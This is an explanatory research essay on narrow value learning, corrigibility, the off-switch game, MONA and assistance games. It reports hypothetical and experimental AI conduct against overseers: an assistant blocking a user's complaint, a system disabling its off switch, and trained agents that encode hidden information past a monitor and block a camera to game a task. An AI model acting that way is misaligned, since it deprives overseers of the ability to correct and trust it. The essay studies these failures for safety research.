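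The line between narrow and ambitious value learning is blurrier than the definitions suggest, because both kinds of learner have some model of what people ultimately want. They differ in how exact the model must be and how the system uses it. This difference still matters because a rough model that helps a system interpret a request can be wrong in places without the mistake affecting every action.

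*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) later formalized the worry about dollars using an example with three states. A system spends most of its time in a common state worth 0. From there it can pass through an instrumental state worth −1 to reach a terminal goal worth some large number *M*, after which it returns to the common state for a long wait. The best policy is to keep heading for the goal. But if the learned reward credits the instrumental state with *M*/20, because the person visibly wants to get there, the system can collect *M*/20 at every step by staying in that state, which beats the average from rare visits to the goal. It therefore stays there forever and earns −1 per step under the person's real reward, the worst result the example allows.

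Marklund and colleagues also show how a system could learn such a reward. When people choose between two options, they consider what each will lead to, but a common method of reward learning assumes the choice reflects only the rewards along the way. If people compare single steps, the learned reward equals the long-run value of each state, plus a constant. This is a toy example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a more general theorem to future work. Their system also optimizes a fixed reward over an unlimited horizon, whereas Shah's narrow learner would keep receiving data, and a user who found it hoarding dollars could object. But the result supports the commenter's main point that even slightly confusing means with ends can be harmful, so the corrections have to arrive in time.

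### Neglected problems in a crowded field

Narrow value learning was already a huge field in 2019, though the people in it did not use that name. Shah thought it was still worth working on for someone worried about AI safety, who might reasonably have preferred a less popular subject, because the subset of its problems relevant to long-term safety seemed to him quite neglected.

Much of the existing research improved an algorithm in one domain by building in knowledge of that domain, which Shah thought was not very relevant to long-term concerns. Some of it also relied on hand-coded features. For a driving system, a programmer might list speed, distance to the next car and position in the lane, and assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of those three numbers. The system then only has to find the weights, because the programmer has done most of the difficult work by choosing the list.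 Shah did not think researchers could make that assumption for more powerful AI systems. He called his estimates of how neglected each problem was speculative, since many of the eight problems had no advocate whose arguments he could defer to.

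## From learned preferences to an AI system that accepts correction

Shah names goal-directedness and people's imperfect knowledge of their own values as the two big-picture problems in turning narrow value learning into an aligned AI system. As far as he could tell in 2019, nobody outside the AI safety community was working on how to do this.

### Why a narrow learner needs feedback and may resist it

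Shah compared ambitious value learning to programming a driverless car to get from San Francisco to Los Angeles without sensors. The programmer would have to work out all the steering in advance by predicting the weather, the friction of every stretch of road and the movements of every other car. Nobody can predict these things exactly, and the errors would compound along the way. A car with sensors needs only a rough plan, because it can detect when it drifts and steer back.

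For an AI system, the unpredictable part of the journey is how people's wishes change as technology and circumstances change, and the sensors are fresh evidence about those wishes. The need for this evidence creates a problem:

1. People's instrumental values change over time.
2. A system that has learned only these values, and acts on its own for a long time, therefore needs continuing feedback.
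3. The obvious design keeps an estimate of the reward function, updates it with each new piece of evidence, and always takes the action that scores best on the current estimate.
4. An update makes the system's later actions serve a different reward function, so on the current estimate most updates look harmful.
5. Disabling the updates therefore looks like a good plan.

For example, suppose an assistant currently estimates that its user wants as many meetings as possible. If it predicts that the user will soon make a complaint that leads to fewer meetings, blocking the complaint scores well. Shah also pointed out that this design has inconsistent preferences over time, since at each moment it treats its next correction as an obstacle.

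He did think one aspect of it was worth keeping, that the goals come from the human. He hoped the human and the AI system could pursue goals effectively together, without the AI system being goal-directed on its own.

### Reward uncertainty and the assistance game

The design fails because it chooses actions using an estimate that is bound to change. The proposed fix is reward uncertainty, where the system keeps a probability distribution over reward functions and chooses actions that account for what it may learn later. The system then has an incentive to keep learning, because more evidence helps it do well under whichever reward function is true.

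The assistance game, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), is the formal version of this idea. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), Fern and colleagues (2014) and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) introduced it independently. It consists of:

- a set of states *S*, with a set of actions for the human and another for the AI system;
- a transition rule *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*<sub>H</sub>, *a*<sub>R</sub>), which gives the probability of each next state after the human does *a*<sub>H</sub> and the AI system does *a*<sub>R</sub>;
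- a shared reward function *R*(*s*, *a*<sub>H</sub>, *a*<sub>R</sub>; *θ*), where *θ* stands for what the human wants;
- a prior probability distribution over the starting state and *θ*, and a discount factor *γ* that gives later rewards less weight.

The human knows *θ*, while the AI system knows only the prior over it. Both try to maximize the same expected discounted reward, E[Σ *γ*<sup>*t*</sup>*R*], and the human's actions carry information about *θ*. In the best joint strategy, the human typically teaches by choosing informative actions, and the AI system learns about *θ* by creating situations in which the human would act differently under different values of it.

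Shah thought the purpose of CIRL was to clarify what rational cooperation between a human and an AI system would be, given fixed preferences. He warned against reading it as a blueprint for an aligned system.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a small assistance game to study whether a system would let a human shut it down. The system can act at once without asking the human, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or defer, which means proposing the action and waiting for the human to allow it or press the off switch.

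Suppose the system believes that an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. Deferring to a human who never makes mistakes is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average, because the human blocks the action whenever it would do harm. The system therefore does better by leaving the off switch alone.

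Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this holds generally. If the human chooses rationally, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the system assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, even if the system is very confident that the action is good.

The result weakens when the human makes mistakes. If the human gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, deferring is worth 0.6 × 10(1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10*e* = 6 − 10*e*. This is more than 2 only if *e* is below 0.4, which is also the probability the system gives to the action being bad. These two numbers are equal whenever the possible gain and loss are the same size and the system thinks the action is more likely to be good than bad. A system that is 99% sure the action is good would therefore defer only to a human who errs less than 1% of the time.

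Sometimes we don't want a system to defer to the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. When deference is wanted, a designer cannot guarantee it by making the system as uncertain as possible. In their simulations, the system was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

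Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows that even a small chance of human error can stop an AI system from deferring. Suppose an assistant is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice, and believes the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. Asking a perfectly reliable Alice is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, because she would approve the booking 90% of the time, and it would then be worth 45 on average. If her answer is misleading with probability *e*, asking is worth 40.5 − 41*e*, so the assistant stops deferring once *e* exceeds about 1.2%.

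The answer may mislead because of a noisy channel, a lie or self-deception, and a system that understands people well will give these possibilities some weight. Whether it then defers depends on its prior. Neth points out that a good prior is presumably as hard to specify as a good reward function. This is a serious objection, since uncertainty was introduced because rewards are hard to specify.

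Neth also distinguishes deferring from learning. If Alice's answers mislead 2% of the time, the assistant loses nothing by listening to her, but it will book the hotel whatever she answers. The proof also assumes that the system maximizes expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs correctly, which may not be true of real systems. *The Oversight Game* cites a result by Garber and colleagues that private information can lead even aligned agents to resist shutdown.

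### Fully updated deference

The off-switch game gives the system three options but leaves out a fourth, which is to disable the switch, learn all it can about what people want, and then act on what it learns. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this option themselves. In the numerical example, deferring to a human who errs 10% of the time is worth 5. Disabling the switch and learning first is worth 6 if the system can find out the action's value in some other way without any loss.

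Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) call this the problem of fully updated deference. A system defers to people because it expects to learn something, so it has no reason to defer once it has nothing left to learn. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the danger with a system that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The system has a reason to ask people which colour they prefer, but once it knows the answer is red, it has no reason to let them stop it.

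This ends badly only if the true reward is not among the system's candidates. Suppose the action in the numerical example is really worth −50 because of a side effect that neither candidate includes. The system gathers evidence, concludes that +10 fits better, and acts. A human who noticed the side effect would press the switch, but the switch no longer works.

Shah replies that if the candidate rewards include the true one with enough weight, and the system reasons well, an attempt to shut it down is strong evidence that it is doing something wrong. It should stop doing that thing, and eventually it will identify the true reward. It might still disable its off switch, but only because it knows what people want better than they do, and the outcome would be better for them. In a forum discussion, Shah described such a system as aligned but not corrigible. His own objection to relying on reward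 uncertainty is that designers will probably misspecify the candidates. They therefore want a system that accepts shutdown even when its beliefs are wrong, which reward uncertainty doesn't provide.

In an exchange with Yudkowsky in the 2022 article, Stuart Russell, the founder of CHAI, answered that MIRI's example works only by giving zero probability to all but a few absurd goals. He said a sensible system would start with a broad prior, converge gradually, and act cautiously or ask permission in the meantime. Yudkowsky replied that a system stops exploring when more evidence is no longer worth gathering, which can happen well before it is certain, and that it can foresee that point and protect itself in advance. He expected that any learning rule people currently know how to write down would have settled far from true human values by the time the system stopped exploring.

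Russell also argued that a small error need not matter. He said that if the prior excludes the true reward function but includes one that is "0.1% different", people would still get at least 99.9% of the available value. But he measures the difference by the outcome, so his claim is true by definition. A reward function can look nearly right and still lead to a terrible outcome when a system maximizes it. In Marklund and colleagues' example, the system stays forever in an instrumental state.

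Russell and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about whether a system could end up with a wrong model of people that no evidence would correct. Yudkowsky and Shah largely agree on the narrower question of shutdown. An off switch is most useful when the designers have made a mistake they don't know about, but reward uncertainty protects people only from the mistakes the designers allowed for.

### People who do not know their own reward function

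An assistance game also assumes that the human knows *θ* exactly. Shah called this unrealistic, and his comparison with the driverless car doesn't apply here, because the car's passengers at least know that they want to go to Los Angeles. If people are still working out what they want, the system has to learn from some of their behaviour and disregard the rest. Shah asked how it could avoid updating on behaviour that conflicts with a person's "true values" while still updating on everything else.

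Suppose a student means to revise but watches television instead. If the system expects someone who prefers television to watch it on 90% of evenings, and someone who prefers to pass the exam to watch it on 30%, each evening of television triples the odds that the student prefers television. Ten such evenings in a row multiply the odds by 59,049. The calculation does not identify those evenings as lapses, and it could not do so from behaviour alone.

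Shah wondered whether a system could avoid such mistakes by always staying uncertain. But a system that reasons well should become very confident when it has enough evidence. A designer could force the system to stay unsure, but it would then ignore good evidence along with bad.

Permanent uncertainty might not even produce caution, because caution depends on the system expecting to learn something useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a system that cannot learn more about its reward behaves exactly as if it were certain that its reward was the average of the possibilities. In the off-switch example, a human who answers at random (*e* = 0.5) leaves the system as uncertain as before, but deferring is now worth only 1, so the system acts.

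People's values can also change, and an AI system can change them. Neth mentions that a proposal might alter Alice's preferences, but sets this complication aside. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formally models such changes. It replaces the single reward function with a family of them, one for each state of mind the person might be in, and lets the system's actions affect which state comes next.

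In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He values the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each further exposure at +100. If the system maximizes Bob's total satisfaction, judged at each step by his preferences at the time, converting him is the better strategy over three or more steps. Scoring by Bob's initial preferences protects him if he starts out uninterested, but if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him that way and convert him back if he changes his mind.

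Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives, including satisfying the person's final preferences, satisfying the preferences the person would have had without the AI system, and looking only one step ahead. All eight either encourage influence that people might not want or are too cautious. The most cautious one allows the system to act only if every version of the person would be at least as well off as without it. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets this condition.

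This is a strong argument against expecting a better formula to settle whose preferences count. It is a weaker argument against building assistants because, as Carroll and colleagues observe, people help one another acceptably without such a formula.

### Indirect and direct corrigibility

Shah expected a narrow value learner to be safe mainly because it would be corrigible. The system would learn and optimize the overseer's narrow values, and corrigible behaviour would hopefully follow. This is plausible because Christiano's list of instrumental goals includes staying in control of AI systems. Shah called the approach indirect because its designers want a system that tries to help its overseer but build one that does something slightly different.

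The direct approach is to train for corrigibility itself. Shah mentioned that this could be done by building in a core of corrigible reasoning or by having the system imitate a human overseer who has learned to behave corrigibly. He was slightly less optimistic about the indirect approach, but thought it was far too early to be confident.

Later theoretical work has mostly strengthened the case for the direct approach. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes that the off-switch result applies only to a system that is already trying to maximize a human's utility, which nobody knows how to ensure. It proposes a way to modify any goal so that a system pursuing the modified goal will accept updates. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that a small set of separate utility functions is enough to make a system corrigible, even without uncertainty about people's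 preferences, in a version of the off-switch game where each side sees only part of the situation.

A proof about a system with the right utilities doesn't show how to train such a system. *The Veto Variable* describes Christiano's more practical hope that rewarding deference and penalizing attempts to avoid shutdown will make corrigibility stable. The risk is that the system learns to defer only in situations like those in training.

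### Shah's later work at Google DeepMind

Shah is the senior author of a 2025 paper on a training method called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA). An ordinary reinforcement learning system learns to take actions that lead to high rewards later, including through strategies that no human understands. MONA reinforces each action only for its immediate reward plus an approval score, an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The system can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer.

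This is close to what Shah wanted in 2019, because the foresight comes from people. Disabling a learning system brings a benefit only later, so MONA would reinforce it only if the overseer approved. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) prove in *MONA* that a system trained this way has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to manipulate the overseer's current approval.

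They tested the method in three settings, and found that ordinary reinforcement learning led to cheating in all of them while MONA did not:

- **Writing code:** a language model wrote test cases and then a program to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests. With MONA it got a lower training score, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer, so that there was room for improvement.
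- **Assessing loans:** a model summarized an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, undetected by a monitor.
- **Pushing boxes:** in a simple grid world, a system should push one box into a hole. With ordinary training, it learned to block the camera that would have ended the task, and pushed in two.

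The loan result is imperfect evidence that monitoring teaches models to hide things. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the model still concealed nationality, probably because it already tended not to mention it.

MONA also depends on approval that doesn't use actual outcomes. When the researchers based approval in the loan task on the decisions of a fixed copy of the model, the cheating returned. The method doesn't address cheating in a single step, such as flattering the user. It also doesn't solve the problem of influence, since Carroll and colleagues show that a system looking only one step ahead can still prefer clickbait. And a system trained with MONA probably couldn't find a move like AlphaGo's move 37, which looked like a blunder to top Go players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues therefore don't recommend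 the method for current systems, and present it as preparation for much more capable ones.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the perfect approval signal in the box-pushing task with a learned one. In the original data, the system cheated 91.5% of the time with ordinary training and never with MONA. With Heath's best learned approver, the system also never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. These were small pilot runs with far less training than the original, and a system that rarely accomplishes anything has few chances to cheat, so the results don't show that learned approval is safe.

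The broader plan in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) relies much more on direct training than on inferring a reward function. It suggests training systems to tell users what they are doing, to check before taking important and irreversible actions, and to pause or act conservatively after unexpectedly negative feedback. A developer can specify these corrigible behaviours without a theory of human values. The plan still uses uncertainty, but mainly to help choose training examples and decide when a monitor should pass a case on for closer review.

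The plan relies on amplified oversight when people cannot judge an AI system's work unaided. AI systems help the overseer, for example by pointing out flaws in one another's answers. The aim is feedback as good as a person could give if they understood all of the system's reasons and could reflect without limit. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people may be systematically biased even on fairly simple questions, and suggest modelling and correcting those biases if necessary. So the question of which behaviour reflects a person's real values still arises, but about the feedback instead of the reward function.

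The plan also covers the possibility that training fails. Developers would treat the AI system like an untrusted insider, limiting its access and monitoring what it does, so that they could still prevent serious harm if it did not accept correction.

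## How the AI system and the human should interact

A system that learns from people depends on their feedback, whether it infers a reward function or trains directly on an overseer's approval. But feedback can be ambiguous. A thumbs-up might mean that an answer was the best possible, that it was better than the last one, or that the person has stopped checking. Shah's second group of problems is about how people and the system interact, and he thought researchers could already study some of these problems with systems less capable than people.

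### What the system assumes about the person

In Shah's view, the AI system that turns everything into paperclips in the familiar story is misinterpreting feedback. It treats its reward function as describing the best behaviour in every possible environment, although the designer could not have considered them all. To interpret the reward function better, the system needs a model of how people come to give such feedback.

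The usual model in IRL is Boltzmann rationality, which means that people choose better options more often, but not always. For a single choice,

P(*a*) = exp(*βR*(*a*)) / Σ<sub>*b*</sub> exp(*βR*(*b*)),

where *R*(*a*) is the reward for option *a*, the sum runs over all the options, and *β* sets how reliably the person picks the better one. Suppose tea is worth 2 to someone and coffee is worth 1. With *β* = 1 the person picks tea 73% of the time, with *β* = 5 more than 99% of the time, and with *β* = 0 half the time. In a task with many steps, the best total reward the person could expect after each action replaces *R*(*a*).

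Choices alone do not reveal *β*, because someone who picks tea 73% of the time might have a strong preference and choose carelessly, or a weak one and choose carefully. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested wrong values of *β* in simple grid worlds and found that slightly underestimating the demonstrator's rationality did less harm than overestimating it. This makes sense, because a system that overestimates rationality treats slips as signs of what the person wants.

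The parameter *β* can also vary. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward function to people's comparisons between outputs and then trains a system to score well on it. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes adjusting *β* to give comparisons less weight when a bias has probably distorted them.

But for any positive *β*, the model implies that a person prefers the option they pick more often, so it is wrong about the student with the television. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that the model also doesn't describe someone who is still finding out what they like. That paper instead models a person who chooses using their own estimate of the reward, which becomes more accurate over time.

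Inverse reward design (IRD) applies similar reasoning to a reward function that a designer has written. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, assume that

P(*r̃* | *r*\*, *M*) ∝ exp(*β* E[*r*\*(*ξ*)]),

where *r̃* is the written reward, *r*\* is the true one, *M* is the training environment, and *ξ* is what a system does in *M* when it optimizes *r̃*. In other words, designers tend to write reward functions that lead to good behaviour in the environment where they test them. The formula assumes nothing about other environments.

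Shah gives the example of a boat race. Suppose the designer wrote "maximize the score" and tested it on courses where the boat got the highest score by winning. "Win the race" would have led to the same behaviour, so the designer is about equally likely to want either. On a course where the boat can score by going round in circles, the two goals lead to different behaviour. The system can then ask the designer, or do something that is good under both.

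Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose the second option and had the system plan for the worst case among the likely rewards. In one example, a robot trained on grass and dirt encounters lava. A robot that takes its reward literally drives through it, while the IRD robot goes round, because good behaviour in training is no evidence about lava. The drawback is that the IRD robot would presumably also avoid a harmless new surface.

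People also praise or criticize a system while it is learning. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. They told each participant that the dog was already bad, alright or good at this. The dog behaved to match that description for two rounds, then always took the same safe but slow route in the third. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants gave the first step of that route an average of +9.8 after bad behaviour, −18.3 after alright behaviour and −10.8 after good behaviour.

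Their learning algorithm, COACH, therefore treats feedback as a critique of current behaviour. It interprets the number as an advantage, *A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*), which is the total reward expected after an action minus the total expected from the learner's usual behaviour. If three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10, the middle one has an advantage of +5 for a learner that usually takes the worst action, and −5 for one that usually takes the best. A system that added up the feedback as reward could learn to repeat a cycle of actions that keeps earning praise.

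The advantage explains why the sign changes, but it doesn't fit the experiment perfectly. A dog that repeats its usual acceptable behaviour has an advantage of 0, yet people gave it negative feedback.

### Learning biases instead of assuming them

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn from data how people plan. In their example, a graduate student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. A system that assumes the wrong bias might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so the student can write it again.

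They simulated twelve demonstrators in small grid worlds. One was optimal, five had biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and the other six were noisy versions of these. A neural network learned how each demonstrator turned rewards into behaviour, and the researchers then searched for the rewards that would make the network reproduce that behaviour. They scored each method by planning optimally with the inferred reward and measuring what share of the maximum possible true reward the plan earned.

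| Method | Average share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assume the demonstrator is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assume Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learn both together without that starting point | 2.6% |

Learning the biases helped, but the neural network was only an approximate planner. For an optimal demonstrator, an exact planner earned 98.1% of the possible reward, compared with 86.9% for the network that had learned from known rewards. But the exact planner earned only 8.7% when the same demonstrator chose noisily.

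Both successful versions of the method still assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. One also needs the true rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 demonstrations, and the other assumes that the person is close to optimal. The version with neither the true rewards nor that assumption produced the 2.6% result, which is what Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would lead one to expect. Shah and colleagues did not test the method on real people.

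*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the planner and trains a network to predict rewards directly from behaviour. On Shah's benchmark, the network scored close to the maximum for every kind of demonstrator. In a simulated task where a robot arm had to pick up and place an object, the network inferred the reward from gestures that only reached towards the goal. A robot trained on that reward closed 82% of the distance to the goal, compared with 90% for one trained on the true reward.

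This is a large improvement, but the network learned from 1,280 tasks, each with 10,000 states whose true reward the researchers knew. A simulator can easily supply those rewards, though nobody knows the true reward for most of what people want. The method also requires people to behave the same way after training as they did during it.

### How much a small error matters

No model of people will be exactly right, so the value of this work depends on how much harm a small error does. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, in any task with continuous actions, a person's behaviour can be arbitrarily close to the assumed model while the system infers a very different reward. But the proof uses a contrived person, whose behaviour differs from the model only at the exact actions in the data.

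They also proved a more encouraging result:

E‖*θ̃* − *θ*\*‖² ≤ (2/*c*) × *D*.

Here *θ̃* and *θ*\* are the inferred and true reward parameters, and *D* measures how far the person's real choice probabilities are from the assumed ones (their KL divergence), averaged over the situations the person encounters. The constant *c* comes from a condition called strong log-concavity, which roughly requires that if raising a reward parameter makes an action less attractive, raising it further never makes the action attractive again. Under this condition, halving the error in the human model halves the bound on the error in the reward.

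Hong and colleagues tested this with ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers made the system's model of the players more accurate, its estimate of the intended landing site improved. Small errors in the model did not produce terrible estimates.

This is good evidence that better human models are worth having, but the unknown reward in the game was a single number. Hong and colleagues also found a simple navigation problem where their condition fails. They measured errors in the reward, not in what a system would do with it, and they acknowledge that in some environments small differences between rewards lead to large differences in performance.

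The kind of error people make also matters. Schwarzer and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Skalse and Abate that assuming Boltzmann rationality reliably identifies the best behaviour only if people take the best action more often than any other.

A bias can even be useful if the system knows about it. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a person could go for either of two prizes but might fall into a hole. A rational person moves away from the hole whatever the prizes are worth, so an observer learns nothing about them. An over-optimistic person heads for the larger prize, so an observer who knows about the bias can tell which prize that is.

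### Choosing what to ask

Shah's next problem is how the system should manage the interaction to learn the most. Active learning studies this problem, and in it a system chooses the question whose answer it expects to help most. Suppose the boat in the race assigns equal probability to its designer wanting a win and wanting a high score. If both goals call for the same route, the boat gains nothing by asking. If they call for different routes, and the right one is worth 10 and the wrong one 0, guessing yields 5 on average and asking yields 10. Asking is then worthwhile if the interruption reduces the value by less than 5.

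*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), which Shah helped write, applies this idea to IRD. The designer picks a reward function from a set of options, and the system can choose the options to make the designer's pick informative. The options can be simple weighted sums of features even if the true reward is more complicated.

In an assistance game, a system can also learn without asking, by watching what the person does while it helps. Until recently, researchers had solved such games only with a handful of possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduces a Minecraft game with more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals. A human and an assistant build a house together, but only the human can see the plan. Both get +1 for each correct block they place or remove and −1 for each mistake.

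Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method, did badly at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. Its neural network predicts which block belongs at each location and what the human will do next. The system uses these predictions to simulate possible sequences of moves, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero does in chess, and trains the network to choose the moves that turn out best.

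Laidlaw and colleagues first tested the assistants with a simulated human on houses they had not seen in training:

| Assistant | Human actions | Share of house built by assistant | Total completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | – | 70.8% |
| Best PPO version | 191 | 7.2% | 74.1% |
| AssistanceZero | 158 | 27.0% | 79.8% |

The best PPO version was rewarded only for its own actions. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could encourage an assistant to stop the human from acting.

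They also compared eight models of the human. Two were reinforcement learning systems trained only to build the house well, one of them roughly Boltzmann-rational. These predicted real players' actions poorly, built much faster than people, and produced the worst assistants. Three others imitated recordings of five people. They predicted individual actions best but built too slowly, probably because small errors accumulated. The other three combined imitation with planning and produced the best assistants. After ten minutes, the model the researchers chose had finished 75% of a house on average, compared with 80% for real people.

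Sixteen people then built a house alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human expert, and with a real expert, in varying order. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the expert. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections, removing similar blocks after someone removed one or two wrong ones.

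This shows that assistance games can work at a much larger scale than before. But the participants had an exact plan in front of them, so the study did not test Shah's harder case of people who don't fully know what they want.

Laidlaw and colleagues think the same approach could teach language models to ask clarifying questions. RLHF usually rewards a single response, which discourages a model from asking questions that only help later. In their proposal, one language model plays a user with a hidden task, the assistant talks to it over several turns, and another model judges at the end whether the assistant completed the task, so the assistant would benefit from asking about anything unclear. They did not test this, and its success would depend on how closely the simulated user resembled a real one.

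### Training people to give feedback

Most research is about adapting AI systems to people, but Shah thought there were probably also gains from having people adapt to AI systems. What people should learn depends on the method. With inverse reward design, designers need to test a reward function thoroughly in the training environment, but can worry less about other environments. With ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, people need to demonstrate the task as well as possible.

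Shah also suggested training overseers to think hard about consequences, avoid risks and keep options open, so that AI systems would learn to do the same. He hoped people could relax once the systems had learned these concepts.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether people can learn to answer the way an algorithm expects. Participants compared short paths in a delivery game, where a vehicle loses a point for each move and gains points for coins and for reaching its destination. Many algorithms assume that people prefer the path that has earned more total reward so far, while others assume that they prefer the path with less regret, meaning better decisions. For example, winning a lottery earns more reward than losing, but buying the ticket was a bad decision either way.

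The researchers tried showing people the relevant number for each path, teaching them the rule, and changing only the question, for example from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"

| Intervention | People per group | Closer to total reward? | Closer to regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the number | 39–43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Teach the rule | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
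| Teach the rule, then use a different game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Change the question | 9 | Yes (p < 0.05) | Not significantly |

Showing the number is only a proof of concept, because it requires already knowing the true reward. Teaching people the regret rule did not carry over to a new game, perhaps because it tired them out. Those participants reported more trouble concentrating. There was also less room for improvement, because people's answers were closer to regret than to total reward even without training.

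In a version of the game with random events, a question meant to move people towards a third rule significantly moved them towards regret instead. The interventions mostly improved the learned reward functions, but teaching people the total-reward rule made the functions worse in the original game, even though people's answers fitted the rule better.

One objection is that this makes people adapt to the algorithm, when it should be the reverse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they are trying to change only how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. This is convincing for their experiments, because they told participants what everything in the game was worth and could check the learned reward against those values.

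Outside a game, nobody can make that check. The same paper cites evidence that people sometimes override their own judgments when they think they are training an AI system. It suggests treating their feedback as survey responses instead of direct observations of stable preferences. If people partly work out what they want while answering, a different question could change what they want as well as what they say.

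Shah's cautious overseers may answer more cautiously than they would choose for themselves. A system that takes their answers at face value would then overestimate how much they value caution. To avoid this, its model of the overseers would have to account for their training.

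## Finding, combining and generalizing preference information

In 2019, AI systems mostly learned preferences from demonstrations, comparisons and rankings, all of which take people's time. Shah's last three problems are about what else a system could learn from, what it should do when its evidence conflicts, and whether a learned reward still works in a new environment.

### Preferences in the state of the world

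A robot that arrives in a furnished room can learn about people's preferences before anyone gives it feedback, because people have already arranged the room to suit themselves. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) presents an algorithm based on this observation. In its main example, Alice tells a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a fragile vase in the way. She has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still intact, so she has probably been avoiding it.

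The algorithm is a version of IRL that observes only the final state of the room, *s*<sub>0</sub>, and none of the behaviour that led to it. For each candidate reward *θ*, it adds up the probability of every history that could have ended in that state:

p(*s*<sub>0</sub> | *θ*) = Σ p(*s*<sub>−*T*</sub>, *a*<sub>−*T*</sub>, …, *s*<sub>0</sub>, *a*<sub>0</sub> | *θ*).

It then picks the *θ* that makes the observed state most likely. Suppose Alice would break the vase on 20% of walks across the room if she didn't care about it, and on 1% if she did. After ten walks, the vase survives with probability 0.8<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.11 if she doesn't care and 0.99<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.90 if she does. An intact vase therefore multiplies the odds that she cares by about eight. A carpet provides much less evidence, because it looks the same whether or not she likes walking on it.

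The robot adds the inferred reward to the one Alice specified and plans with the sum. In small grid worlds, this worked better than general rules against side effects. One such rule penalized any departure from the original state, so in a room with a moving toy train, the robot immediately broke the train to keep it in place. The new algorithm left the train alone, and in another grid world it inferred from two apples in a basket that Alice wanted more apples picked.

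The method failed when the vase was far from any route Alice would have taken. The vase's survival was no evidence of her wishes in that case, so the robot walked through it. Oddly, the robot did better when it wasn't given Alice's starting point, because it then took into account starting points from which she would have had to walk around the vase.

In these experiments the robot had a list of relevant features and knew exactly how its environment worked. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced the list with learned features and trained neural networks to simulate backwards from the observed state. The method still needed a simulator of the environment. From one snapshot of a simulated cheetah balancing on its front leg, the system learned to balance fairly well but occasionally fell.

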